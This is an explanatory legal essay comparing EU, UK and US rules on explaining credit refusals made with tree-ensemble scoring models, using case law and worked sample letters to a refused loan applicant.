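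The deployer must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in reaching the decision and of the decision's main elements. Explaining the system's role includes saying, for example, whether the score settled the outcome or was one consideration among several. The decision's main elements can include factors the model never used. If an officer refused a loan partly because of an unsigned form, the explanation should say so. The article requires the deployer to provide these explanations only on request.

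How much influence the system must have is open to argument. AlgoSoc reads the reference to the system's "role" as covering everything from purely advisory systems to those that fully determine the outcome. Recital 171 of the act is narrower and refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. Like the GDPR's Recital 71, it is not binding, but it could influence how a court interprets "on the basis of". A lender whose officers give the score little weight could therefore argue that it owes no explanation.

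Article 86 covers decisions taken by a deployer, which is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. If a bank buys a finished score, the bureau operates the system and the bank takes the decision, so it is uncertain whether either is a deployer that took a decision. A court could follow SCHUFA and treat the score as the bureau's decision, but that judgment interpreted a different law. This uncertainty does not arise when a bank runs its own ensemble, because the bank both operates the system and takes the decision.

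Article 86 has two further limits. EU law may create exceptions, as may national law that complies with EU law. Article 86 also applies only to the extent that EU law does not provide the same right elsewhere. An applicant who can get an explanation under the GDPR must therefore use the GDPR, and the Consumer Credit Directive may also displace Article 86 for many consumer loans. AlgoSoc concludes that Article 86 is mainly useful as a last resort, for partly automated decisions and for systems that use no personal data.

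### Whether Article 86 already applies

The AI Act was due to apply in general from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027.

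On the wording of the amended Article 113, Article 86 kept the general date and has applied since 2 August 2026. The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the main duties of providers and deployers, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, also stresses that the omnibus postponed only certain obligations and left the general date unchanged.

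There is a respectable argument that Article 86 does not apply until December 2027. It concerns "high-risk" systems, and the provision that makes Annex III systems high-risk, Article 6(2), does not apply until then, so arguably no system has that status yet. Some official and professional summaries could also give readers the impression that everything was postponed. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) and the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* both give December 2027 for the obligations of providers and deployers of Annex III systems, and neither mentions Article 86.

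The text better supports the earlier date. Parliament and the Council listed the sections they were postponing and did not include Article 86. Their reason for the delay also fits Article 86 poorly, since a bank can explain a refusal without waiting for a technical standard.

For most private lenders, however, the amended Article 111(2) may make the dispute irrelevant in practice. For a high-risk system put into service before Chapter III's date of application, the act applies to operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date onwards. Every credit model now in use predates that date, 2 December 2027. Read literally, the provision exempts these models' deployers from Article 86 until the designs change significantly, whenever Article 86 itself starts to apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.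 The Commission's list of questions still gives the pre-amendment cut-off for existing systems, 2 August 2026.

Lenders regularly retrain tree ensembles, which can replace every tree and threshold while the features and purpose stay the same. Article 111(2) doesn't make clear whether this is a significant change in design. If it is, an old credit model will lose its exemption at the first retraining after December 2027; otherwise, it can stay exempt for years.

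### Proposed GDPR changes and the UK rules

In November 2025, as part of the same simplification package, the Commission also proposed amending the GDPR to turn Article 22 into a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. A decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it, which would remove the guidelines' strict reading and make the contract exception much easier for lenders to use. Another amendment would let controllers refuse access requests, or charge for them, if people abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might then argue that an applicant who wants an explanation in order to sue is abusing that right.

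The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act and the EU's aviation and machinery rules, but not the GDPR. Until Parliament and the Council adopt the GDPR proposal, controllers have to apply Article 22 as it stands.

The United Kingdom has already loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect in February 2026. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and requires controllers to consider how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22B restricts significant automated decisions that use sensitive data. For decisions that use only other data, a lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions, but it still needs an ordinary legal basis.

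In return, Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant automated decision. The controller must give the person information about the decision, let them make representations, and enable them to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D allows the government to further define meaningful involvement and significant effects by regulation. The UK rules therefore permit automated decisions more freely than the EU's, but their binding safeguards include a duty to inform people about decisions, which is absent from the EU's Article 22. SCHUFA does not bind British courts, which may decide for themselves whether a credit bureau's score is a decision.

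### Applying the tests to the loan applicant

| Law | Trigger | Who owes the explanation | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which another organisation draws strongly | The controller that takes the decision, or the bureau that produces such a score | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on an Annex III system's output that the person considers harmful, where no other EU law gives the right | The deployer that takes the decision | 2 August 2026 on the text, or 2 December 2027 on the rival reading. Systems in service before December 2027 are exempt until significantly changed |
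| UK GDPR, Article 22C | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The controller | February 2026 |

The applicant in the three-tree example has a score of −1.3. Suppose first that the lender is in the EU and its website refuses the loan immediately. No human took part in the decision, and the GDPR gives the refusal of an online credit application as an example of a serious effect. Unless a law authorises the decision, the lender must show that automation was necessary for the contract or that the applicant explicitly consented. Under Article 15, it must also explain the decision if the applicant asks, so Article 86 adds nothing to the applicant's right to an explanation.

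Now suppose a loan officer sees the −1.3 and confirms the refusal, as the office does with every negative score. The result is the same, because the officer has no real influence.

In a third version, the officer has the full file and the power to overrule the score. The officer checks the bank statements, confirms that the applicant did miss the payment, considers a letter about a new job, and still refuses. The decision is probably no longer solely automated, in which case the GDPR explanation tied to Article 22 is not required. Article 86 could still require one, since the officer relied partly on a high-risk system's output. The lender would have to explain what part the score played and why the letter did not change the outcome. But if the lender put the model into service before December 2027 and has not significantly changed it since, Article 111(2) appears to exempt the lender from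 that duty. An applicant whose case got a careful human review may for now have a weaker right to an explanation under these two laws than one whom the website refused automatically.

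## What European law requires the explanation to say

When Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading authority on what those words require is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a judgment the Court of Justice of the European Union gave on 27 February 2025 in a case about a phone contract.

### The refused phone contract

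A mobile operator refused to conclude or extend a contract with a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too poor. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to explain the logic behind the assessment. The bureau challenged the order, claiming trade secrecy, but Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against it in October 2019. The bureau had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court found that this did not let her understand how it had calculated her score.

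That ruling became final, but the bureau disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, refused because it thought the bureau had already said enough. CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which had to determine what the bureau had to tell her. The court noticed that the information she had received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, yet she had actually been assessed as unable to pay €10 a month.

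The Vienna court appointed an expert, who considered four items the minimum:

- the personal data about CK that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the bureau gave CK on each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the bureau to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answer. The Vienna court agreed that she needed all this, reasoning that a controller could otherwise supply false information without anyone knowing.

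For a tree ensemble, the expert's list covers nearly the whole model, because the intervals lie between the trees' thresholds and the values come from the leaves. The three-tree lender could meet the first four demands with its table of seven leaf values and the applicant's three facts. A lender with 500 trees might have to send tens of thousands of intervals and values.

### What the Court of Justice required instead

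The Court of Justice did not adopt the list. It held in paragraph 58, and again in its formal answer in paragraph 66, that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

The Court began with the word "meaningful" and, like Selbst and Powles, compared several language versions. Some stress usefulness or relevance and others importance or intelligibility, and the Court treated these meanings as complementary. In paragraphs 55 and 56, it said that the information is mainly meant to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot fully do without understanding the reasons for it. In paragraph 57, it recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it reached.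 The judgment ended the dispute of 2016 and 2017 on that point.

In paragraph 59 the Court held that a controller cannot comply by simply sending a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The second item on the expert's list would therefore not have satisfied the duty even if the bureau had supplied it. The first item is still partly required, because under paragraph 61 the person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used. Under the same paragraph, the complexity of the operations does not excuse the controller from the duty to explain, so a lender cannot answer that 500 trees are too many to describe.

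Paragraph 62 matters most to anyone choosing an explanation method. In it, the Court said that for profiling like that in CK's case, the Vienna court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This describes a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not use the term. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary by Katja Langenbucher and Kevin Bauer, gives the example of whether the operator would have accepted CK with one credit card fewer. It contrasts this with information about how the bureau computes the score, which the expert seems to have wanted.

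In paragraph 62, however, the Court wrote that the national court "could" accept such an answer, among other possibilities, and only for profiling of this kind. It is also unclear whether a counterfactual can be the whole answer, because "You would have got the contract with one card fewer" does not list the data the bureau used or describe its procedure. A controller is safer giving a counterfactual with a short account of the procedure than giving the counterfactual alone.

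The Court also dealt with the two conflicting assessments of CK. If the bureau had never given her the profile it supplied to the operator, she could obtain it through her right of access. Under paragraph 65, the bureau must also explain why that profile differed from the result it had told her. But the Court did not give CK the other people's scores that the expert wanted to use to check the answer. As the Court noted in paragraph 63, the right to check that the underlying personal data are correct comes from another part of Article 15. An applicant can therefore check whether the lender has the right income on file, but will usually depend on an authority or a court to find out whether the explanation matches the model.

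### When the controller pleads trade secrecy

EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The thresholds and leaf values of a lender's ensemble could well qualify, but the fact that the lender counts missed payments seems much less likely to.

Under paragraphs 74 to 76 of the judgment, a controller that considers part of the answer secret must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person receives. The same procedure applies when an answer would reveal other people's personal data. The person may receive only part of the information, but secrecy should not lead to withholding all of it. An Austrian statute had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise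 a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a provision, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance.

The Federal Administrative Court applied this procedure on 28 May 2025, in another person's case against a credit bureau. It had suspended that case until the Court of Justice ruled. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the bureau at first denied making automated decisions and claimed to hold no specific scores for the complainant. The proceedings revealed that the bureau had given companies a score of 2.02 for the complainant and a "traffic light" rating of 2, which meant very good creditworthiness.

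The bureau also claimed trade secrecy, but it did not specify which information was secret, and it did not submit the material despite repeated requests from the court. The court rejected the claim and gave the bureau four weeks to explain the logic of its scoring and state more precisely its purposes for processing the data, or face enforcement. The order came more than six years after the first complaint, made in December 2018.

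### How national courts have filled in the detail

The phrase "procedure and principles" is vague, and German courts have read it fairly broadly. According to the editorial headnotes to LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court in Bavaria ruled in April 2025 that the explanation must cover which input data affect the score, how, and with what weight. The headnotes also state that a credit bureau's trade secrets do not bar this claim, which is a more categorical position than the Court of Justice's balancing test.

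Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave more detailed guidance on 21 October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of them. In 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a letter with a table of the scores it had passed to its customers over the previous year, with a rating for each type of data, such as past payment problems or the length of his credit history. The probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in SCHUFA's answers to the same bank, and the letter did not explain why.

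The German court held that if such a score amounts to an automated decision, a list of data types rated from "++" down to "–" is not enough. SCHUFA would have to explain the criteria behind each rating and how it weights the data types against one another. It would also have to address obvious puzzles, such as widely differing scores. It would not have to supply a complex formula or describe every step, and the GDPR does not oblige it to show how scientifically sound its model is.

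SCHUFA formally won all four appeals. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the cases go back to the appeal court in Dresden, which must check whether each score decided how a company treated the claimant. The claimants must also redraft two requests that the Federal Court found too vague. One of these asked for the criteria that influence the score "most strongly". This is vague for a tree ensemble because different ways of measuring a feature's influence can rank the features differently.

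Austria's data protection authority ruled similarly in 2025 against the credit bureau KSV1870 and an energy supplier that had rejected a customer because of the bureau's automated rating. The privacy group noyb (2025), which represented the customer, reports that the authority found the rating unlawful and ordered both companies to explain their decisions comprehensibly. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* adds that the customer was refused within minutes of applying. The bureau must disclose its scoring principles, the influence of each item of data and the consequences of the score, in terms an average person can understand.

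Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has been stricter about when the duty arises. It overturned a ruling against a company because the duty applies only when there is an actual automated decision with a significant effect, not just the possibility of one. This limits who can demand an explanation but doesn't change what the explanation must contain.

### A checklist for a tree ensemble

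These rulings concerned credit bureaus, and the Court of Justice did not discuss tree ensembles. The last column marks the inferences needed to apply the Court's judgment to tree ensembles. Paragraph numbers refer to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

| Task | What it means for a tree ensemble | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Name the data used | Give the applicant's own features and their values, so that mistakes are visible | Settled (paragraphs 61 and 63) |
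| Describe the real procedure | Explain how the score arises, where the cut-off lies and which rules operate outside the trees | Settled in general (58). Including the cut-off and outside rules is an inference |
| Explain the right model | Keep the version of the ensemble and the row of data that produced the score, because retraining can replace every tree | Inference from "actually applied" |
| Explain this result | Go beyond a list of features that matter across all applicants | Settled in principle (57). The amount of detail is open |
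| State what would have changed it | Give values that would have reversed the refusal | An accepted option that may suffice (62), but not compulsory |
| Explain the weighting | Say how the features count against one another, including in combination | Required by German courts. The Court of Justice did not say so expressly |
| Account for conflicting scores | Explain why the lender or bureau told the applicant one thing and used another | Settled (65). The German Federal Court extends this to unexplained swings between scores |
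| Keep it short and plain | Do not send code, leaf tables or a printout of 500 paths | Settled (59) |
| Deal with secrets | Identify the secret material and submit it to the authority or court | Settled (74 to 76) |

The judgment does not require an interpretable model. A lender may use a 500-tree ensemble as long as it can explain the results. The Court did not name a method for producing explanations or say how accurate they must be.

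The law states no error tolerance, which matters for post-hoc explanations. Each applicant has a separate right to an explanation of the principles "actually applied" to their data. If a lender's method names the wrong main reason for one refused applicant in 20, its 95% average accuracy is a poor defence against the applicant who received a wrong explanation. On this reading, an error would breach the duty if it changed the stated reasons, but a small numerical error that left them correct would not. No court has yet made this distinction for a tree ensemble.

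### Two answers to the loan applicant

Suppose the lender's website refused the applicant with the score of −1.3 automatically, and the applicant asks why. The lender might reply:

> We assessed your application with an automated system that weights your card use, payment history and income equally. Your score was −1.3 and our minimum is 0. We cannot give further details because our scoring method is a trade secret.

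This letter would almost certainly fail. It lists categories of data but omits the facts the lender holds about the applicant, who therefore cannot spot a mistake in them. The claim about equal weighting repeats the formula that failed in CK's case, and it is also false, because the effect of a missed payment in this model depends on income. In the last sentence, the lender cites secrecy as a reason to explain nothing further, when it should have submitted the secret information to an authority or a court.

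The following answer is plausibly adequate:

> Our computer system refused your application, and no member of staff took part. It used three facts: you have used 80% of your credit card limit, our records show one missed payment in the past 12 months, and you earn €28,000 a year. The system gives every applicant the same starting score, raises or lowers it according to these facts, and refuses anyone who ends up below zero. All three facts lowered your score. A missed payment counts more heavily against people who earn less than €30,000, as you do. Without the missed payment, we would have granted the loan. We would also have granted it if you had used 60% or less of your card limit and earned €30,000, but neither change would have been enough by itself. If any of these facts is wrong, or you think we should consider something else, you can ask a member of staff to review the decision.

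Anyone can check the third paragraph against the table of leaf values. For example, with no missed payment, the score is 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.1. A lender with 500 trees needs a computer to find such statements, but the letter doesn't have to be any longer.

The letter is only plausibly adequate, because no court has ruled on one like it. A German court might ask for more about weighting, since the letter does not say whether card use or the missed payment counted for more. The letter also discloses two thresholds. A lender that considers them secret could write "a substantially lower share of your limit" instead and submit the exact figures to the authority, but the applicant would then know less about what to change.

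For this small model, the lender could perhaps send the table itself with brief guidance. The Court objected to complex formulas and exhaustive descriptions, but a table of seven leaf values is neither.

### Whether the lender must also justify its decision

The second letter describes what the model did but does not argue that refusing the loan was right. Łukasz Górski argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that a technical explanation is not enough without a legal justification, and that the right to explanation should be read to include both.

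Górski's argument rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). The parties to a case expect a judge to argue from the facts and the law, not to report which neurons fired. A judge who relies on an expert witness still has to give reasons and cannot merely cite the expert's conclusion. Górski expects the same of a bank that relies on a score. The bank should set out the facts and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connect them in an argument that the customer and a supervisor can examine. Without such an argument, Górski considers technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" that satisfies the law on paper but gives the customer nothing to act on.

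To justify the decision to the loan applicant, the lender would also have to say why a missed payment within the past year is relevant to this loan, why it treats the missed payment more severely when income is low, and what entitles it to use these data. If the missed payment is a bookkeeping error, the applicant needs only the second letter. But an applicant who objects that the model penalises low earners twice needs the justification too, because the letter contains the rule but no reason for it that the applicant could challenge.

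Górski finds some support in the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, which recommend telling people why the controller considers the categories of data pertinent and why the profile is relevant to the decision. But the guidelines are not binding, and the evidence that technical explanations do not help their readers is indirect. Much of it comes from lawyers who struggled with highlighted passages of text or with explanations of tax decisions. Loan applicants reading a plain letter might do better.

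The case for a narrower reading starts with the wording of the GDPR. Article 15 entitles people to information about the "logic involved" in automated decision-making, which the Court of Justice defined as the procedure and principles for using a person's data. Neither phrase naturally covers a lender's legal grounds for refusing a contract. Under paragraph 62 a national court may accept a statement of how different data would have changed the result, which contains no justification. The German Federal Court's refusal to make SCHUFA defend the scientific soundness of its scores also supports the narrower reading. If a bureau need not show that its model predicts well, it is hard to see how the same provision could oblige it to argue that a refusal was right. Justifying a refusal could also be difficult in practice for a bureau that only calculates a score, since it may know little about the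 contract the customer wanted.

The GDPR also provides a later stage for arguing about the merits of a decision. The explanation lets the applicant decide whether to contest the decision, and a human reviewer must then consider the objection. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, says the bureau must explain its algorithm but need not disclose it. The commentary does not add a duty to defend the decision.

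A still narrower reading would require only the general weights of a model's features across all applicants. Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took that position. Those rulings predate *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and are hard to reconcile with a right to an explanation of the result.

Under current case law, the GDPR requires an explanation specific to the person but probably not a legal justification. Górski's position is stronger as a proposal for how the law should develop than as an account of what Article 15 already requires. Even so, a lender could easily add a sentence on why a missed payment matters. The guidelines recommend it, and the applicant could then dispute the reason as well as the fact.

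## Giving reasons for a refusal of credit

American lenders had to give refused applicants reasons decades before the GDPR. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending, and amendments in 1976 added a duty to explain refusals. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. In the EU, a new directive on consumer credit has imposed a separate duty on consumer lenders since 20 November 2026. Both duties apply even when a decision is not solely automated, so they cover cases that fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

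The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) sets out why Congress wanted lenders to give reasons. A lender that knows it must explain a refusal is less likely to discriminate. Refused applicants learn what they might improve, and can correct the lender if it relied on wrong information.

### The American notice

A lender must send an adverse action notice when it refuses credit, closes an account, worsens an account's terms or declines to raise a credit limit. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, it has 30 days from receiving a completed application to send the notice. The notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. If the reasons aren't included, the applicant has 60 days to ask for them, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may do all this orally.

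A lender must state the principal reasons for the refusal, and they must be specific. It cannot just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender with the three-tree model therefore could not report only a score of −1.3 and a minimum of 0.

The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason because it might puzzle the applicant (the commentary's example is "age of automobile"). However, the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against someone. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Our lender could likewise write "income" without disclosing the €30,000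 threshold or that a missed payment counts more against low earners.

When a lender combines a score with a loan officer's judgment, the commentary also requires the reasons to come from the stage that the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an officer then refuses the loan because of something in the file, the lender must give the officer's reasons. Some lenders leave a middle band of scores for officers to decide, and they must give reasons from both stages when they refuse an applicant in that band.

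Lenders can use official sample forms, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. Form C-1 is a checklist of 23 reasons, such as "length of employment" and "bankruptcy", with a space for others. Form C-3 is a letter for scored applications. A lender that uses the right form properly has met its duty to state reasons. But if the model used a factor that is not on the list, the lender must write that factor in, because ticking the nearest reason does not comply.

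### Choosing the principal reasons

A score with 20 features may have 12 that counted against the applicant, and the lender has to decide which of them were principal. The commentary accepts two methods. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of a reference group:

- applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum for approval
- all applicants

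The reasons given are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either method.

The choice of group can change the reasons. In the three-tree model, the lowest passing score is +0.1, for applicants who have used more than 60% of their card limit and earn less than €30,000 but have not missed a payment. Our applicant has the same card use and income band, so those two features create no difference by themselves. The whole gap of 1.4 points comes from tree 2, which gives the applicant −0.9 and the group +0.5. By the first method, the missed payment is the only reason for the refusal.

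Now suppose half of all applicants have used 60% or less of their card limit. The average effect of card use is then (−0.8 + 0.4)/2 = −0.2. Our applicant's effect is −0.8, which is 0.6 below the average, so by the second method, card use is a reason as well.

Both answers are correct, but they have different uses. The first shows what separated the applicant from people who barely got the loan, but it omits a feature that took 0.8 off the score. Because of that feature, the applicant would be only just above the cut-off once the missed payment was more than a year old. The second describes the weak application more fully, but it might lead someone to pay down a card when that alone would not have reversed the refusal.

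The commentary's methods assume that each factor has its own points, as on a traditional scorecard. In tree 2, the −0.9 results from a missed payment and a low income together. The comparison with barely successful applicants avoids this problem only because those applicants also have low incomes. If the lender compares the applicant with all applicants instead, it needs a rule for dividing the −0.9 between the two features before it can rank them. A 500-tree model would require such divisions throughout. Lenders can use feature attribution to divide a score among the features, but they must be able to show that the results resemble those of an accepted method.

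### The factors behind a bureau's score

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires anyone who takes adverse action based even partly on a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers, to disclose that they used the report. If they also used a credit score, they must give the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries.

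The statute defines key factors as the elements that adversely affected the particular person's score, listed in order of their effect. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) quotes this definition in a footnote. The definition requires a ranking, whereas Regulation B requires only the principal reasons. A bureau that scores people with a tree ensemble therefore needs a defensible way to rank the features.

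Key factors explain the bureau's score, while the reasons under ECOA explain the lender's decision. A lender cannot substitute one for the other. Suppose a lender buys a bureau score that is low because of many recent inquiries, but refuses the loan because the applicant's income is too low. The FCRA notice would list the inquiries, and the ECOA notice would have to give low income as the reason.

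The sample forms also tell applicants that the reporting agency "played no part in our decision" and cannot supply the reasons for it. SCHUFA made a similar argument in the case it lost before the EU's Court of Justice.

### What the CFPB said about complex models

In a 2020 blog post, the CFPB welcomed AI in lending and said the existing rules had "built-in flexibility". It later added a disclaimer that the post was incomplete and that lenders could not use technology if they could not give accurate reasons for its decisions, as the law firm Goodwin recounts in *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022).

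The CFPB's 2022 circular made it the agency's official position that the duty to give reasons applies equally to every credit decision, whatever the technology, and that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB added that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of post-hoc explanations, because these only approximate a model, and that this might be impossible for less interpretable models. On this view, a lender whose model has 500 trees can't rely on an explanation program's output merely because it looks plausible.

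The 2023 circular dealt with how specific the reasons must be. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, the CFPB thought "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender saw profession as a guide to future earnings. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had cut customers' credit because they used pawn shops, night clubs and other disfavoured merchants.

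Covington's *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023) argued that the second circular conflicted with existing law, created uncertainty and showed hostility to new technology, and that the CFPB had issued it without public input. The charge of conflict is weak for the checklist, because the appendix to Regulation B already prohibited ticking the closest reason. It is stronger for the shopping example, because the commentary accepts a phrase as short as "length of residence", and it's not obvious why "purchasing history" should need much more detail. One answer is that "purchasing history" is much less clear about what is being measured.

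### Whether the American rules still stand

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day (NCLC, 2025). In the notice, the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and promised to keep reviewing the documents (quoted in Venable, *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents*, 2025).

The withdrawal did not change the lender's duty, which comes from the statute and Regulation B. The circulars were policy statements that interpreted those requirements and bound nobody outside the agency. Copies of the commentary and the sample forms from 24 August 2026 still contain the rules described above, and neither has an exception for models that are hard to explain. Other federal agencies and state attorneys general can enforce federal consumer finance laws, and consumers can bring their own claims under some of them.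 NCLC advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

Regulation B changed in 2026, but the CFPB does not list any change to adverse action notices. Its *12 CFR Part 1002* describes a rule of 22 April that removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be discriminatory because of its results, even without intent. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July, according to the GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

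A second rule, of 1 May, ended the collection of data on why lenders refuse credit to small businesses. The rule concerned lenders' reports to the government, and the CFPB does not describe any change to the reasons lenders must give applicants. But regulators will have less information to help them notice when a lender gives thousands of businesses the same suspicious reason.

The lender with 500 trees is therefore in much the same legal position as in 2023, but with less guidance. It must still give specific and accurate reasons, although the CFPB no longer officially says that lenders must validate approximate explanations. In practice, a lender that has never checked its explanations will struggle to show that they are accurate.

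### The EU's duty for consumer lenders

Article 18(8) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) applies whenever an assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The consumer may then ask the lender for:

- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision
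- a chance to express their own view
- a review of both the assessment and the decision

This trigger is much broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. The duty applies even if the processing does not decide anything by itself and a loan officer carefully reviews the case. A borrower whose loan is approved can also ask how the lender assessed them. Read literally, the provision could cover an officer who uses a spreadsheet to compare income with expenses. The directive's preamble explains the right by reference to high-risk AI systems, which might support a narrower reading, but Article 18(8) has no such limit.

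Recital 56 of the European Union directive adds that the explanation should include the "main variables". The recital is not binding, but it makes a reply that names no features hard to defend. Neither text defines the "risks" of automated processing, which presumably include the chance that the data are wrong or that the model misjudges an unusual applicant. A lender that knows its model is bad at ranking self-employed people would have reason to tell a self-employed applicant so.

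Lenders must inform consumers of the right. Under Article 18(9), a lender that rejects an application must say so without delay and, where applicable, disclose that it used automated processing and explain how to contest the decision. Under Recital 57, a lender that bases a refusal on a credit database should tell the consumer the result of the search, which database it consulted and what categories of data it took into account.

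The directive generally covers consumer credit of up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" schemes, but excludes mortgages and business loans. Its predecessor covered only loans between €200 and €75,000, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

The directive also affects which model a lender can use. The lender must base the assessment on information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and may not use health data or information from social networks. The three-tree model includes income but not expenses, so the lender would have to consider expenses separately. The duty to explain covers the whole assessment, so an explanation of the trees alone would be incomplete.

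### How far member states have transposed the directive

Member states have to write a directive into national law, unlike a regulation such as the GDPR. Until a country does so, a consumer there generally cannot enforce Article 18(8) against a private bank, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

Member states had until 20 November 2025 to adopt national laws, which had to apply a year later. Most missed the deadline. Cyprus News Agency's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* lists 23 member states, all except Denmark, Hungary, Italy and Slovakia, to which the European Commission sent formal notices for failing to report full transposition. MLex's *EU tells more than 20 countries to apply consumer finance laws* (30 January 2026) reports that the countries had two months to comply.

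Germany has since adopted its law, the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), dated 12 May 2026. The federal gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt) published it six days later. The Austrian Parliament received a bill for a new consumer credit act to replace the existing one. Ireland had published no transposing law by May 2026, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody.

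The Commission's list shows which governments had not reported full transposition, though some of them may have passed most of the necessary rules. Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* lists France as having fully transposed the directive in September 2025, yet France also received a notice. A lender operating in several countries has to check whether each national law is in force and how it words the right to an explanation.

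### What each law would tell the loan applicant

Suppose the lender operates under each law in turn, and took its record of the missed payment from a credit bureau.

| Law | When the lender must act | What the applicant would learn |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | After any refusal, in the notice or on request | The principal reasons, such as "missed payment in the past 12 months" |
| FCRA | After a refusal based even partly on a consumer report | That the lender used a report, and which bureau supplied it. If the lender used a bureau's score, also that score and its key factors |
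| GDPR | On request, if the decision was solely automated | The data used, and the procedure and principles that produced the result |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | On request, if automated processing played any part in the assessment | The logic and risks of the processing, and how it affected the decision |

An American notice could be very short:

> We cannot approve your application. The principal reasons are a missed payment in the past 12 months, the share of your credit card limit that you have used, and your income.

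Listing these three facts would probably satisfy Regulation B if the lender also included the other required details, such as its address and the notice about discrimination. The applicant would know which facts to look at, but not how they worked together or that the lender would have granted the loan without the missed payment.

A European lender could start from the fuller letter that the GDPR calls for and add a passage like this:

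> Our system refuses every applicant whose score is below zero, so your score decided the outcome. It can misjudge people whose records contain mistakes or whose finances have recently changed. You may tell us about your circumstances and ask a member of staff to reassess your finances and reconsider our decision.

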